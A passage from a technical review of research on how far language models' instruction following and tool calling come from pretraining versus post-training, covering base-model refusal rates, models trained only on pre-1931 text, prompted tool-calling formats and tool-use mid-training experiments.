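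When the worked solutions were short, the model trained on instruction data outperformed the other after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and its answers lengthened more smoothly. When the solutions were long, instruction data helped after about 150 steps, but performance still declined later and answers still became far too long. So a 1% share of instruction data can change what reinforcement learning achieves, though it didn't prevent these later problems by itself. Pyatkin and colleagues' high IFEval scores for Llama and Qwen models trained "from base" may also depend partly on those models' earlier training data.

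None of these experiments compares instruction following with and without the instruction data. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Li and colleagues at Bilibili scored instruction following only for their finished chat models. The LLM-jp-4 team came closer. They scored 16 mid-trained variants on MT-Bench before any instruction tuning, but all the variants were trained on the same core of instruction data. Anyone could easily run the missing test by giving Bilibili's two released models URIAL's prompt or IFEval.

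### Models from before ChatGPT

Some of the best evidence for the pretraining view comes from models too old to have learned from ChatGPT transcripts. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2020, and Askell and colleagues prompted base models to hold conversations in 2021. The LLaMA model that LIMA fine-tuned was also trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release.

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that many researchers attributed entirely to post-training. They gave 100 such requests to three base models: LLaMA 1 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

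On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the matching chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can refuse without having been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Ordinary text contains many examples of people declining to help with something wrong, and a label such as "assistant" may be enough to suggest that kind of character.

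Transcripts may still affect the style of refusals. Qwen and Gemma, both trained after ChatGPT's release, often refused in words similar to those of their chat versions. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, an assistant fine-tuned from it, gave long moral explanations. Comments on the post suggest other causes for the difference. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which leaves fewer examples of people going along with harmful requests. The Qwen team disclosed that Qwen 2's pretraining data included instruction data, and Qwen 1.5's may have too. Kissane and colleagues add that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the request.

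Another comment reports a test of Pythia-12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a collection of text from 2020. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers. When the prompt opened with a sentence or two about a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming it didn't understand or couldn't help. The comment gives no figure for harmless requests, so Pythia may have refused everything under that prompt.

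Zhao and colleagues' tests of URIAL give little sign that newer web text has made base models much readier to act as assistants. If it had, the same prompt should work better on newer models. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, and Meta trained Llama 3 on later text, yet with URIAL's prompt their 70-billion-parameter versions scored almost the same on the first turn of MT-Bench. The prompt may have limited the newer model's score, though. An early data cutoff also can't rule out instruction data that a developer added on purpose, which Hewitt and colleagues suspected of Llama 2.

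### Models trained only on old text

Text from before the first digital computers contains no chatbot transcripts or instruction datasets, but it does include people giving instructions and answering questions, in cookbooks, catechisms and letter-writing manuals. Training a model only on such text is therefore the cleanest available test of what text prediction can produce without text from modern assistants.

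In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the modern model on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

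To see whether such a model can learn a notation absent from its training data, the team tested old-text and web-trained models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All of the old-text models' correct programs were either a single line or a small change to a program in the prompt. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

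That success is modest, but Talkie had to infer from the prompt which sign to change, and it can't have learnt this from instruction data or, barring stray modern documents, from code. In-context learning of a formal notation therefore doesn't depend on earlier training with instructions. The web-trained models' large lead is weak evidence either way about the effect of instructions, because those models were trained on a great deal of Python.

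To turn talkie into an assistant, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on requests and responses drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging talkie's answers to new requests. On requests kept out of training, Claude's average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The 2.0 is talkie's score after fine-tuning on the old books, not the base model's score. The rise suggests that fine-tuning left plenty to improve, and that preference training with a modern judge supplied much of that improvement. However, Claude judged the answers both in training and in the evaluation, so part of the gain may come from talkie learning Claude's preferences. After preference training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

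Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern language out of the tuning as well. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, going through them about two and a half times. For the tuning data, each response could use only words from a passage of old text, plus common words such as "the" and "this". The team made two sets:

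- 1,030 examples modelled on LIMA's, for which Claude wrote most of the instructions;
- 287,860 examples with instructions written by TypewriterLM itself, after some training in writing them.

Luo and colleagues tested both tuned versions on the 263 IFEval prompts that suited a model from 1913. The version tuned on 1,030 examples scored significantly below the tuned talkie on all four of IFEval's measures, and the version tuned on 287,860 examples did so on only one. More examples therefore seem to help, as Raghavendra and colleagues found with modern models, but the evidence is indirect because Luo and colleagues don't report a test of the two versions against each other. The amount of training also differed less than the set sizes suggest. The large set has about 280 times as many examples, but the model went through it once and through the small set 15 times, so it processed only about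 19 times as many examples with the large set.

The two versions ranked in the opposite order on open-ended requests. The version trained on 1,030 examples won 46.5% of comparisons against GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on old text that its developer had then tuned on modern AI answers. The version trained on 287,860 examples won 42.0%. Carefully selected examples may be enough for good general answers, while following precise instructions takes more training. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found much the same with modern models.

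All of these models score poorly on IFEval. The tuned talkie satisfied 22.6% of individual instructions under strict checking, and GPT-1900 satisfied 15.4%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got 26.6% from a model that started with random weights. The two tests used different prompts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a model could get scores this low by matching forms without understanding the requests.

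Low scores don't show that old text lacks what instruction following needs, because these models have other handicaps. They are small by current standards, and their training text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learns 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises that to about 70%. The tests are also worded in modern English. When Luo and colleagues had everyday reasoning questions rewritten in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of a modern 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

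Some modern text also got into the training data. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, and an early TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because a library had catalogued later volumes of a journal under the year the journal began. A few such documents are unlikely to have taught either model how an assistant behaves. Using Claude in tuning is a bigger problem because it makes the tuned versions no longer a clean test, even if the base models are.

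### Can a prompt alone make an old-text model follow instructions?

The most useful experiment would give an untuned model trained on old text a well-made prompt, with worked examples in the style of its period, and compare how well it and its tuned version follow instructions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but two studies come close by testing untuned and tuned versions on the same questions.

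Luo and colleagues described historical events to several models and asked, in a plain question, what each event was and when it happened. For events before the model's cut-off date, the talkie base model gave the right year and some further correct detail 2.9% of the time, and the tuned version did so 34.5% of the time. TypewriterLM went from 0.9% to 6.2% with the larger tuning set. Most of the facts must have come from pretraining, though talkie's tuning data included material from encyclopedias. As with GPT-3's failure on the moon landing prompt, a base model rarely gives a useful answer to a bare question, even when its pretraining data probably contained the answer.

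Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested talkie on 866 questions about what people knew and how they wrote between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a context, such as a history of education in India that an Indian nationalist published in 1922, and asks for an answer that fits it. The team had an AI judge compare the models' written answers with real historical ones. In a separate test that required no writing, they checked whether each model gave a real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

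| Type of question | Writing an answer: base | Writing an answer: tuned | Ranking answers: base | Ranking answers: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 1.5 | 6.3 | 39.5 | 37.4 |
| Writing a passage to order | 12.6 | 32.9 | 24.9 | 23.8 |
| Knowledge and inference | 20.3 | 22.6 | 44.0 | 25.1 |

Tuning made talkie much better at writing passages to order, but it did not help talkie recognise a good answer, and on knowledge questions it made talkie much worse at this. The results fit a pattern proposed by Hewitt and colleagues, in which a base model already ranks the right answer above a wrong one but seldom writes it. Here the pattern appears in a base model whose training data almost certainly contained no assistant replies, and the wrong answers are harder to spot than the randomly chosen ones in Hewitt's test. The support is uneven, though, because on writing tasks neither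 version is clearly better at ranking than chance, which is roughly 12% to 25% with three to seven wrong answers per question.

On knowledge and inference, the base model wrote answers almost as well as the tuned one, though it scored only 2.9% on Luo and colleagues' questions. The two tests differ in content and scoring, but the context in each of Underwood and colleagues' questions may also have helped by showing what kind of text should come next. If so, a better prompt might improve the base model's answers further, perhaps by presenting each request as an entry in a household manual, followed by the reply.

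Running the same prompt on talkie's web-trained twin would show how much modern text adds. If the twin did better, it would still be hard to tell whether chatbot transcripts were the reason, because the modern web also has many forums, help pages and step-by-step guides that people wrote long before ChatGPT. Separating those causes would require a third model with the same architecture, trained on web text from before November 2022.

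## How far prompts alone get a model to call tools

One of the earliest methods for giving a language model tools used only a prompt. Still, tool calling seems harder to elicit by prompting than conversation, because pretraining text is full of people answering questions but contains far fewer records of someone calling a program and reading the result. Many researchers therefore assume that models learn tool calling in post-training.

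### ReAct: tools from a few worked examples

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, look things up in Wikipedia. It could write three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of an article, `lookup` returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` gave the final answer. The prompt contained up to six questions that the team had worked through by hand. An invented example in the same format would be:

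```
Question: In which town was the author of Peer Gynt born?
Thought: I need to find out who wrote Peer Gynt, then find that person's birthplace.
Action: search[Peer Gynt]
Observation: Peer Gynt is a play in verse by the Norwegian dramatist Henrik Ibsen. ...
Thought: The author is Henrik Ibsen. I need to search for him next.
Action: search[Henrik Ibsen]
Observation: Henrik Ibsen was born in Skien, Norway, in 1828. ...
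Thought: Ibsen was born in Skien, so the answer is Skien.
Action: finish[Skien]
```

A new question follows the examples. The model writes a thought and an action, software runs the action and adds the observation, and the model continues from there. The thoughts have no effect outside the text, but they can influence the next action because they are part of the text the model continues.

PaLM picked up the format, but looking things up didn't always help. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, it got 27.4% right with ReAct and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory. On Fever, a test of checking claims, it scored 60.9% with ReAct and 56.3% from memory. The researchers read a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers and attributed 56% of the failures without tools to invented facts, but none of the failures with ReAct. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the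 same thought and action, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures.

ReAct did better at tasks that consist mainly of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an object and putting it away, PaLM was given two worked examples and won 71% of games with the best set of prompts. With the thoughts removed from the examples, the best result was 45%. An agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of chore won 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, PaLM bought an item that met every requirement 40.0% of the time when given one example. A system trained on 1,012 human demonstrations did so 29.1% of the time, and human experts did so 59.6% of the time.

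These scores are long out of date, but PaLM predates the routine training of models on tool calls, which makes it a better test of prompting than most newer models. The prompt needed a very large model, though. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After these models were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts, ReAct became the best of the four, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompt tried on the 62-billion-parameter one.

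The ALFWorld prompts also provided more than a format, because each game came with examples of the same type of chore. The prompt for a heating task, for instance, contained two complete solutions to heating problems. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that this similarity explains most of ReAct's success in such tasks, and that even using synonyms in the examples can affect performance. If so, the prompt supplied a plan that the model adapted to new objects and rooms.

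### The same model in native and prompted mode

Most later work on tool calling uses the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It tests single calls, several calls at once, tasks that take several turns, and requests for which the model should make no call. To score a call, a program parses it into a function name and arguments and compares these with a reference answer, so two calls that differ only in spacing get the same score.

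*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes BFCL's two modes. In native mode, the software serving the model extracts the calls from its output, while in prompted mode the benchmark parses the written reply itself. The study ran models in both modes where it could and reported the better score. A list of BFCL scores may therefore compare one model's native calls with another's prompted calls.

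Two OpenAI models from 2024 did worse in native mode than with prompting alone, even though native mode uses the format from training. In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both models on the second version of BFCL, leaving out the tests that call live services. They ran each mode with and without a seven-step template that included checking whether any function is relevant, converting values to the right type and rechecking the draft call.

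| Model | Added instructions | Native mode | Prompted mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 74.79 | 78.52 |
| GPT-4o | Seven-step template | 80.26 | 80.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 74.72 | 80.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Seven-step template | 79.79 | 80.24 |

Prompted mode led by about four to six points without the template but by less than one point with it. In native mode the models didn't write out the steps, so the instructions alone were enough to raise their scores. This suggests that prompted mode led because of the guidance in its prompt, not because plain text is an easier format for calls. A prompted mode needs fairly long instructions. In the version that *Notation Matters* (2026) adapted to compare notations, the system prompt explains the format, lists the tools and shows the outline of a call.

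Native scores also depend on the serving software. If its parser misses a correctly written call, the model loses the point. Extra guidance doesn't help every model. The template lowered Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct's score from 77.33 to 73.28, and a plain request to think step by step lowered it to 62.25. Dang and colleagues suspect that reasoning first disrupts the model because it was trained heavily on direct calls.

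### A YES or NO for each tool

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) drops JSON altogether. The prompt lists the tools in plain English, with an instruction to think about which are relevant. The model then writes the name of every tool followed by YES or NO, and ends with "Assessment finished." A simple program reads the list and runs the tools marked YES. A separate step, usually another model call, then writes the reply to the user.

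One study compared native calling with a YES/NO list of tools on ten models, in two invented settings: a customer service agent for a music venue, with seven tools, and a mental health assistant, with eight. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Over 6,400 trials, accuracy was 69.1% with native calls and 87.5% with the YES/NO list. Open-weight models gained more, rising from 58.7% to 84.8%, while closed models rose from 79.6% to 90.2%. The gain was 21.2 points with the original prompts and tool descriptions, and 15.4 points when another model reworded them.

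The 6,400 trials are less evidence than they sound, because they all come from the same 32 user messages. The comparison also changed several things besides the format:

- The YES/NO prompt told models to think first, and the native prompt didn't.
- Models using the list only had to choose tools, while a separate step handled the reply.
- Having to write a verdict on every tool makes it hard to overlook one.

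Johnson and colleagues suggest that separating the choice of tools from the reply and requiring a verdict on every tool both helped. But either change, or the instruction to think first, could also have helped with JSON. A model could think first and then fill in a JSON checklist with true or false for each tool. Without a comparison with that approach, we can't tell how much of the 18.4-point gain came from abandoning JSON.

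The scoring may also have penalised native calling. Fourteen of the 32 messages needed several tools at once, and each trial allowed only one response. A model that called one tool and would have called the next after seeing the result failed the trial, although it might have completed the task in a real application.

The tools also took no arguments, and no task went beyond one message. For the weather tool in the Oslo example, a YES would leave the software without a place or a unit. Structured formats such as JSON are most useful for passing this kind of information, which the experiment did not test.

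Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment on 14 models, using their own software but the same settings and user messages. The YES/NO list again did better than native calling, by 62.3% to 47.4%. But the 47.4% includes a score of 0% for a model in any condition where at least 70 of its 80 trials ended in an error. Counting only the trials that worked, native calling scored 51.9%, which narrows the gap from 14.9 points to 10.4.

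Somma and colleagues emphasise that native calling produced 755 errors and the YES/NO list only 51. Two models account for 627 of the 755. One of them, a Mistral model that they describe as having no native tool calling, failed in all 320 of its trials. A prompt that works at all is an advantage for someone who has to run that model, but the failures are weak evidence of how well models trained for native calling use their own format.

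The overall advantage survived the replication better than the results for individual models did:

| Model | Original, native | Original, YES/NO | Replication, native | Replication, YES/NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82.1% | 48.3% |

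The replication has only partial data for Gemini. Kimi K2's 50-point gain, the largest in the original study, did not appear in the replication. Claude Sonnet 4's native score fell from 85% to 18.8% on the same messages. This drop more likely reflects how the software sent or read the model's calls than a change in what the model could do. Because results differed this much between the two set-ups, it is risky to draw conclusions about any one model from either study.

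### Calls written as code

A programming language is another alternative to JSON, and it can handle arguments. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave models each tool as a Python function and asked them to write a script that called the ones they needed. They compared this with native JSON calls on 309 tasks from BFCL's fourth version, using 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Code did at least as well as JSON with 11 of them, including all five Claude models. The OpenAI results varied much more:

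| Model | Released | JSON calls | Code calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2026 | 73.5% | 84.1% |

Patel and colleagues see a divide between generations, with older models failing at code calls and newer ones succeeding. The table fits this only roughly, because GPT-5.4-mini fails even though it came out seven months after GPT-5, which succeeds. The failures also had a narrow cause. The three weak models wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line crashed. They may well have chosen the right functions and arguments. For most other models, the difference between JSON and code is within the margin of error, which is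 about four or five points on each score.

The newest models do better with code than with JSON partly because their JSON scores are poor. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 73.5% with JSON, below GPT-4o's score from almost two years earlier.

Code was clearly more useful when a task needed many calls. Above about 70 simultaneous calls, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making JSON calls, but it could still write a script that made 100. In chains of 12 or more calls, where each depends on the last, code scored 18.8 points higher. In those chains, however, the models often worked out the intermediate values themselves before running the script, which is possible when a value can be calculated, like the area of a square, but not when it has to be looked up, like the temperature in Oslo.

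Models may call tools better in Python because pretraining data contains a great deal of it, but current models have also had a lot of post-training on writing and running code, and the comparison can't separate the two. The models also still used some tool-calling format. In the paper's example, the whole script is the argument of a command called `execute`, so the model has to make at least one call, to a shell.

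### Names the model would have chosen

A smaller change is to keep the format and rename the tools. Small models often call a plausible but nonexistent tool, such as `get_forecast` when the prompt offers `weather_lookup`. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, suggest that such a model is reverting to names it learned in pretraining. Their method, PA-Tool, therefore finds the name the model would give each tool and uses it in the prompt.

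They show the model only the tool's description and have it propose 32 names. Each name $s_i$ then gets a score for how many of the others resemble it:

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}\big[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest proposal. If the longest has 20 characters, two names count as similar when they are at most four edits apart. The method picks the name that is similar to the largest number of other proposals. Researchers had used the same idea to detect text a model has memorised, since a model tends to produce such text in nearly the same form every time.

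The tests covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing several tools at once rose from 78.7% to 88.3%. On questions for which no tool was suitable, Llama3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. Calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80%. The models improved much less at filling in arguments. On RoTBench, a test with 568 tools, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 10.5 points for choosing the right tool but by only one point for identifying the right arguments.

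PA-Tool is an easy way to get more out of a model without training, but the evidence linking its benefit to pretraining is weak. Names made up by two doctoral-level annotators helped Llama3.1-8B almost as much on most tests, so part of the benefit probably comes from clearer names. Taking the most frequently proposed name sometimes worked better than PA-Tool. A model's preferences also reflect all its training, and Lee and colleagues found that names became more consistent as models trained on tool descriptions, so a strong preference could equally come from later training.

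### Being told that tools exist

In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025; not the Luo of TypewriterLM) first tested Llama 3 Instruct models with instructions alone. The prompt said that a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator were available and gave a format for requests, but no worked examples. The models used the tools, and the larger one used them much more often. On a problem about a doctor's bill, the 8-billion-parameter model without tools wrongly calculated the charge for a half-hour visit at \$300 an hour as \$45. With tools, it sent the whole calculation to the calculator and got the correct total of \$482.

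On average, though, access to tools often made the answers worse. The comparison below is with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without tools.

| Model | Test | Reasoning without tools | One round of tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 66.9% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | TriviaQA | 88.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 45.8% | 75.1% |

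The one large gain is partly an artefact, because the 70-billion-parameter model did unusually badly when it had to reason in a set format. Without that format it scored 66.0%, so tools raised its score by about nine points. When the smaller model could use tools over several steps, its accuracy fell to 54.8% on TriviaQA and 53.1% on GSM8K. The instructions were enough to get usable calls from the models, but not to make them good at judging when a call would help. A test that only checks whether calls are correct would miss this, because a needless search can still be well formed.

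### Base models with tools

GPT-4o, Claude, Kimi K2 and the Llama 3 Instruct models are all post-trained. Their results show that a trained model can often call tools without using its native format. But post-training may have taught these models to follow the instructions in the prompt, and perhaps to recognise situations that call for a tool, so only tests on base models can show how much a prompt achieves by itself.

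Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, ran ReAct's ALFWorld prompts on several small open models. Google's Gemma-2-9b base model completed 25 of 62 games (40%) and its tuned version 37 of 59 (63%). Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model completed 16 of 57 (28%) and its tuned version 14 of 54 (26%). Each model played as many games as it could in 12 hours, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Still, with two solved examples in the prompt, Mistral's base model did as well as its tuned version.

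The largest test is Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, which compares 14 recent base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that take several tool calls. The base models got what the team calls a harness, a simple system prompt combined with more forgiving rules for writing and reading calls. It is the same for every test, so unlike ReAct's examples it can't contain the solution to a similar task. For eight of the base models, the team also measured performance without the harness:

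| Test | One attempt, without harness | One attempt, with harness | Any of 32 attempts, without harness | Any of 32 attempts, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, several turns | 5.6% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 49.1% |
| WebShop | 6.3% | 9.7% | 39.5% | 49.2% |
| ACEBench | 44.2% | 42.6% | 89.3% | 87.7% |

On ACEBench, another tool-calling test, the base models did well even without the harness. On BFCL, the harness nearly tripled their success rate on a single attempt. Some of that improvement may come from the forgiving parser rather than the prompt, but neither involved training. The harness made post-trained models worse, so the team tested those with each benchmark's standard set-up.

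A success rate of 15.6% is far too low for an assistant, and post-trained models did much better on a single attempt. The gap closed as the number of attempts grew, and with large models the base version often overtook the post-trained one. On WebShop, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 caught up after about three attempts. The two versions' results over 128 attempts at each task look very different:

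| Gemma 4 31B on WebShop | Base model with harness | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Tasks solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Tasks never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

This is close to what the intermediate position predicts. The base model could do most of the tasks but none of them dependably, and post-training made the model completely reliable on a quarter of them. However, the post-trained model could no longer solve some tasks that the base model had sometimes solved. The idea that post-training makes abilities easier to use doesn't explain that loss.

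However, counting the best of many attempts overstates how well base models would work in practice. Someone has to recognise the successful attempt, and an agent that buys the wrong item 20 times before the right one has failed at its task. Oh and colleagues recommend base models only where a checker can pick out the good attempts. Some successes may also be luck, since a model that shops almost at random could find a suitable item once in 128 tries. Oh and colleagues chose tests that check intermediate actions partly to reduce this problem. The post-trained models ran with their thinking mode switched off, which may have lowered their scores.

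Given 32 attempts at each BFCL task, an average base model solved 49% of the tasks and failed every attempt on the rest. If every task had the same 15.6% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved more than 99% of them. A better prompt might help with some of the tasks it failed, particularly a prompt with worked examples of calls and results.

The developers of these 14 models haven't fully disclosed how they trained them, and the base versions may have seen records of tool use in mid-training. If so, the harness was partly eliciting behaviour that developers had already taught. This is less likely for PaLM, but PaLM was given examples that closely matched the task. A cleaner test would use a similar harness on two copies of the same base model, one mid-trained with tool-use records and the other without.

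## What training adds to tool calling

Since ordinary text contains so few records of tool use, developers have to make most of the training data for tool calling themselves. An early method, Toolformer (2023), had the model make its own. As Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, describe it, the model added calls to its training text and kept those that lowered the loss on the text that followed. In symbols, it keeps a call $c$ with result $r$ if

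$$L(x \mid c, r) < L(x)$$

where $x$ is the text after the call and $L$ is the loss on it. Suppose a page reads "The hall is 23 metres by 14, so its floor covers 322 square metres." The model proposes a calculator call just before "322", and software runs it and inserts the result. If the probability of "322" rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2, the loss on the number falls from 6 bits to 1, and the call stays. A search for the history of concert halls at the same point would make "322" no likelier, so the filter drops it.

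The filter therefore selects for calls that help. Llama 3 lacked the judgement to choose such calls when it had only written instructions. The filter works better for sums and look-ups than for actions such as cancelling a meeting, because the results of those actions seldom help predict existing text. The model must also be able to propose sensible calls before this training begins.

Developers now usually train tool calling in up to three stages. Mid-training mixes records of tool use into a large body of other text. Supervised fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of complete records, each with a request, the calls, their results and a reply. In reinforcement learning, the model works in simulated environments, where software imitates the tools and tracks what each call changes.

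In the two supervised stages, developers must decide which parts of a record the model should learn to write. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from NVIDIA, trains only on the assistant's turns, including its tool calls. Training on the tools' responses as well made the model worse after fine-tuning.

### The same base models with and without tool-use mid-training

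*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of mid-training using Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. Both are base models, though they may already have been trained on some instruction data, as Qwen 2 was.

The team prepared 20.3 billion tokens of text about tools. Just over half was filtered web pages, PDFs and code, much of it software documentation. A large Qwen model used those documents to write 7.7 billion tokens of questions, answers and tool-use records. For example, it turned an old guide to installing a private network into a question about which line to add to a settings file, then into a conversation in which an assistant installs the network by running commands. The remaining 1.8 billion tokens were other tool-use records, many of them written by GPT-5 models from the specifications of real tools. All the records used a plain chat layout without special tokens.

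One copy of each base model trained on this text and another did not. Both copies then had the same fine-tuning on 100,000 tool-use records, and some went on to 64 steps of reinforcement learning in 526 simulated environments. These are their scores on the third version of BFCL:

| Model | Training | Single call sets, by the makers | Single call sets, from users | Several turns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
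| 4B | Fine-tuning | 59.9% | 43.8% | 15.5% | 39.7% |
| 4B | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 59.7% | 39.9% | 19.0% | 39.5% |
| 4B | Mid-training, fine-tuning | 66.4% | 57.7% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| 4B | All three | 76.4% | 58.5% | 27.6% | 54.2% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning | 66.4% | 51.2% | 25.3% | 47.6% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 39.6% | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| 8B | Mid-training, fine-tuning | 65.7% | 55.4% | 32.3% | 51.1% |
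| 8B | All three | 72.6% | 55.1% | 37.6% | 55.1% |

Mid-training helped both models and made reinforcement learning more effective. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning made the models better at multi-turn conversations but worse at users' single-turn requests, so the overall scores fell slightly. After mid-training, reinforcement learning raised both overall scores by about four points.

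The other two tests are harder. In τ²-Bench, the model serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. MCP-Universe uses real servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Its score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Model | Training | τ²-Bench, one attempt | τ²-Bench, any of four | MCP-Universe, score | MCP-Universe, tasks completed |
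|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Fine-tuning | 8.5% | 20.5% | 13.2 | 1.7% |
| 4B | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 13.0% | 25.5% | 14.5 | 2.2% |
| 4B | Mid-training, fine-tuning | 12.2% | 28.1% | 18.7 | 5.0% |
| 4B | All three | 20.0% | 38.5% | 23.8 | 10.1% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning | 10.4% | 28.1% | 15.2 | 3.4% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 17.6% | 38.1% | 15.7 | 5.0% |
| 8B | Mid-training, fine-tuning | 14.8% | 34.9% | 17.8 | 3.9% |
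| 8B | All three | 21.3% | 39.6% | 25.2 | 9.5% |

The gains are uneven. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 20.0% of airline tasks on one attempt if it had been mid-trained and 31.0% if it had not. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks. If that is the number, adding mid-training to the other two stages raised the smaller model's total from 4 completed tasks to 18, and 13 of the 14 extra tasks were in finance. No version scored above zero on web search.

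Jiang and colleagues also report that their best models beat Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3 models of the same sizes, but that comparison looks unreliable. The official 4-billion-parameter model, with thinking mode off, scored only 39.6% on the single-turn BFCL prompts written by the test's makers. Kovalenko and Redchych got 84.2% on such prompts from the official Qwen3-1.7B, also with thinking off, so the software in the *MidTool* tests probably mishandled the official models' calls. The comparison between training recipes is more reliable because every model in it was fine-tuned and tested in the same way.

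To find out which part of the text mattered, the team changed only the mid-training data for the smaller model and kept the fine-tuning the same:

| Mid-training text | BFCL overall | τ²-Bench, one attempt | MCP-Universe, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 20 billion tokens of Olmo 3's mid-training mix | 43.1% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Filtered documents and code only | 42.3% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
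| The same, plus records based on real tools | 47.6% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| The same documents, plus questions and records written from them | 44.7% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| Everything | 50.3% | 12.2% | 5.0% |

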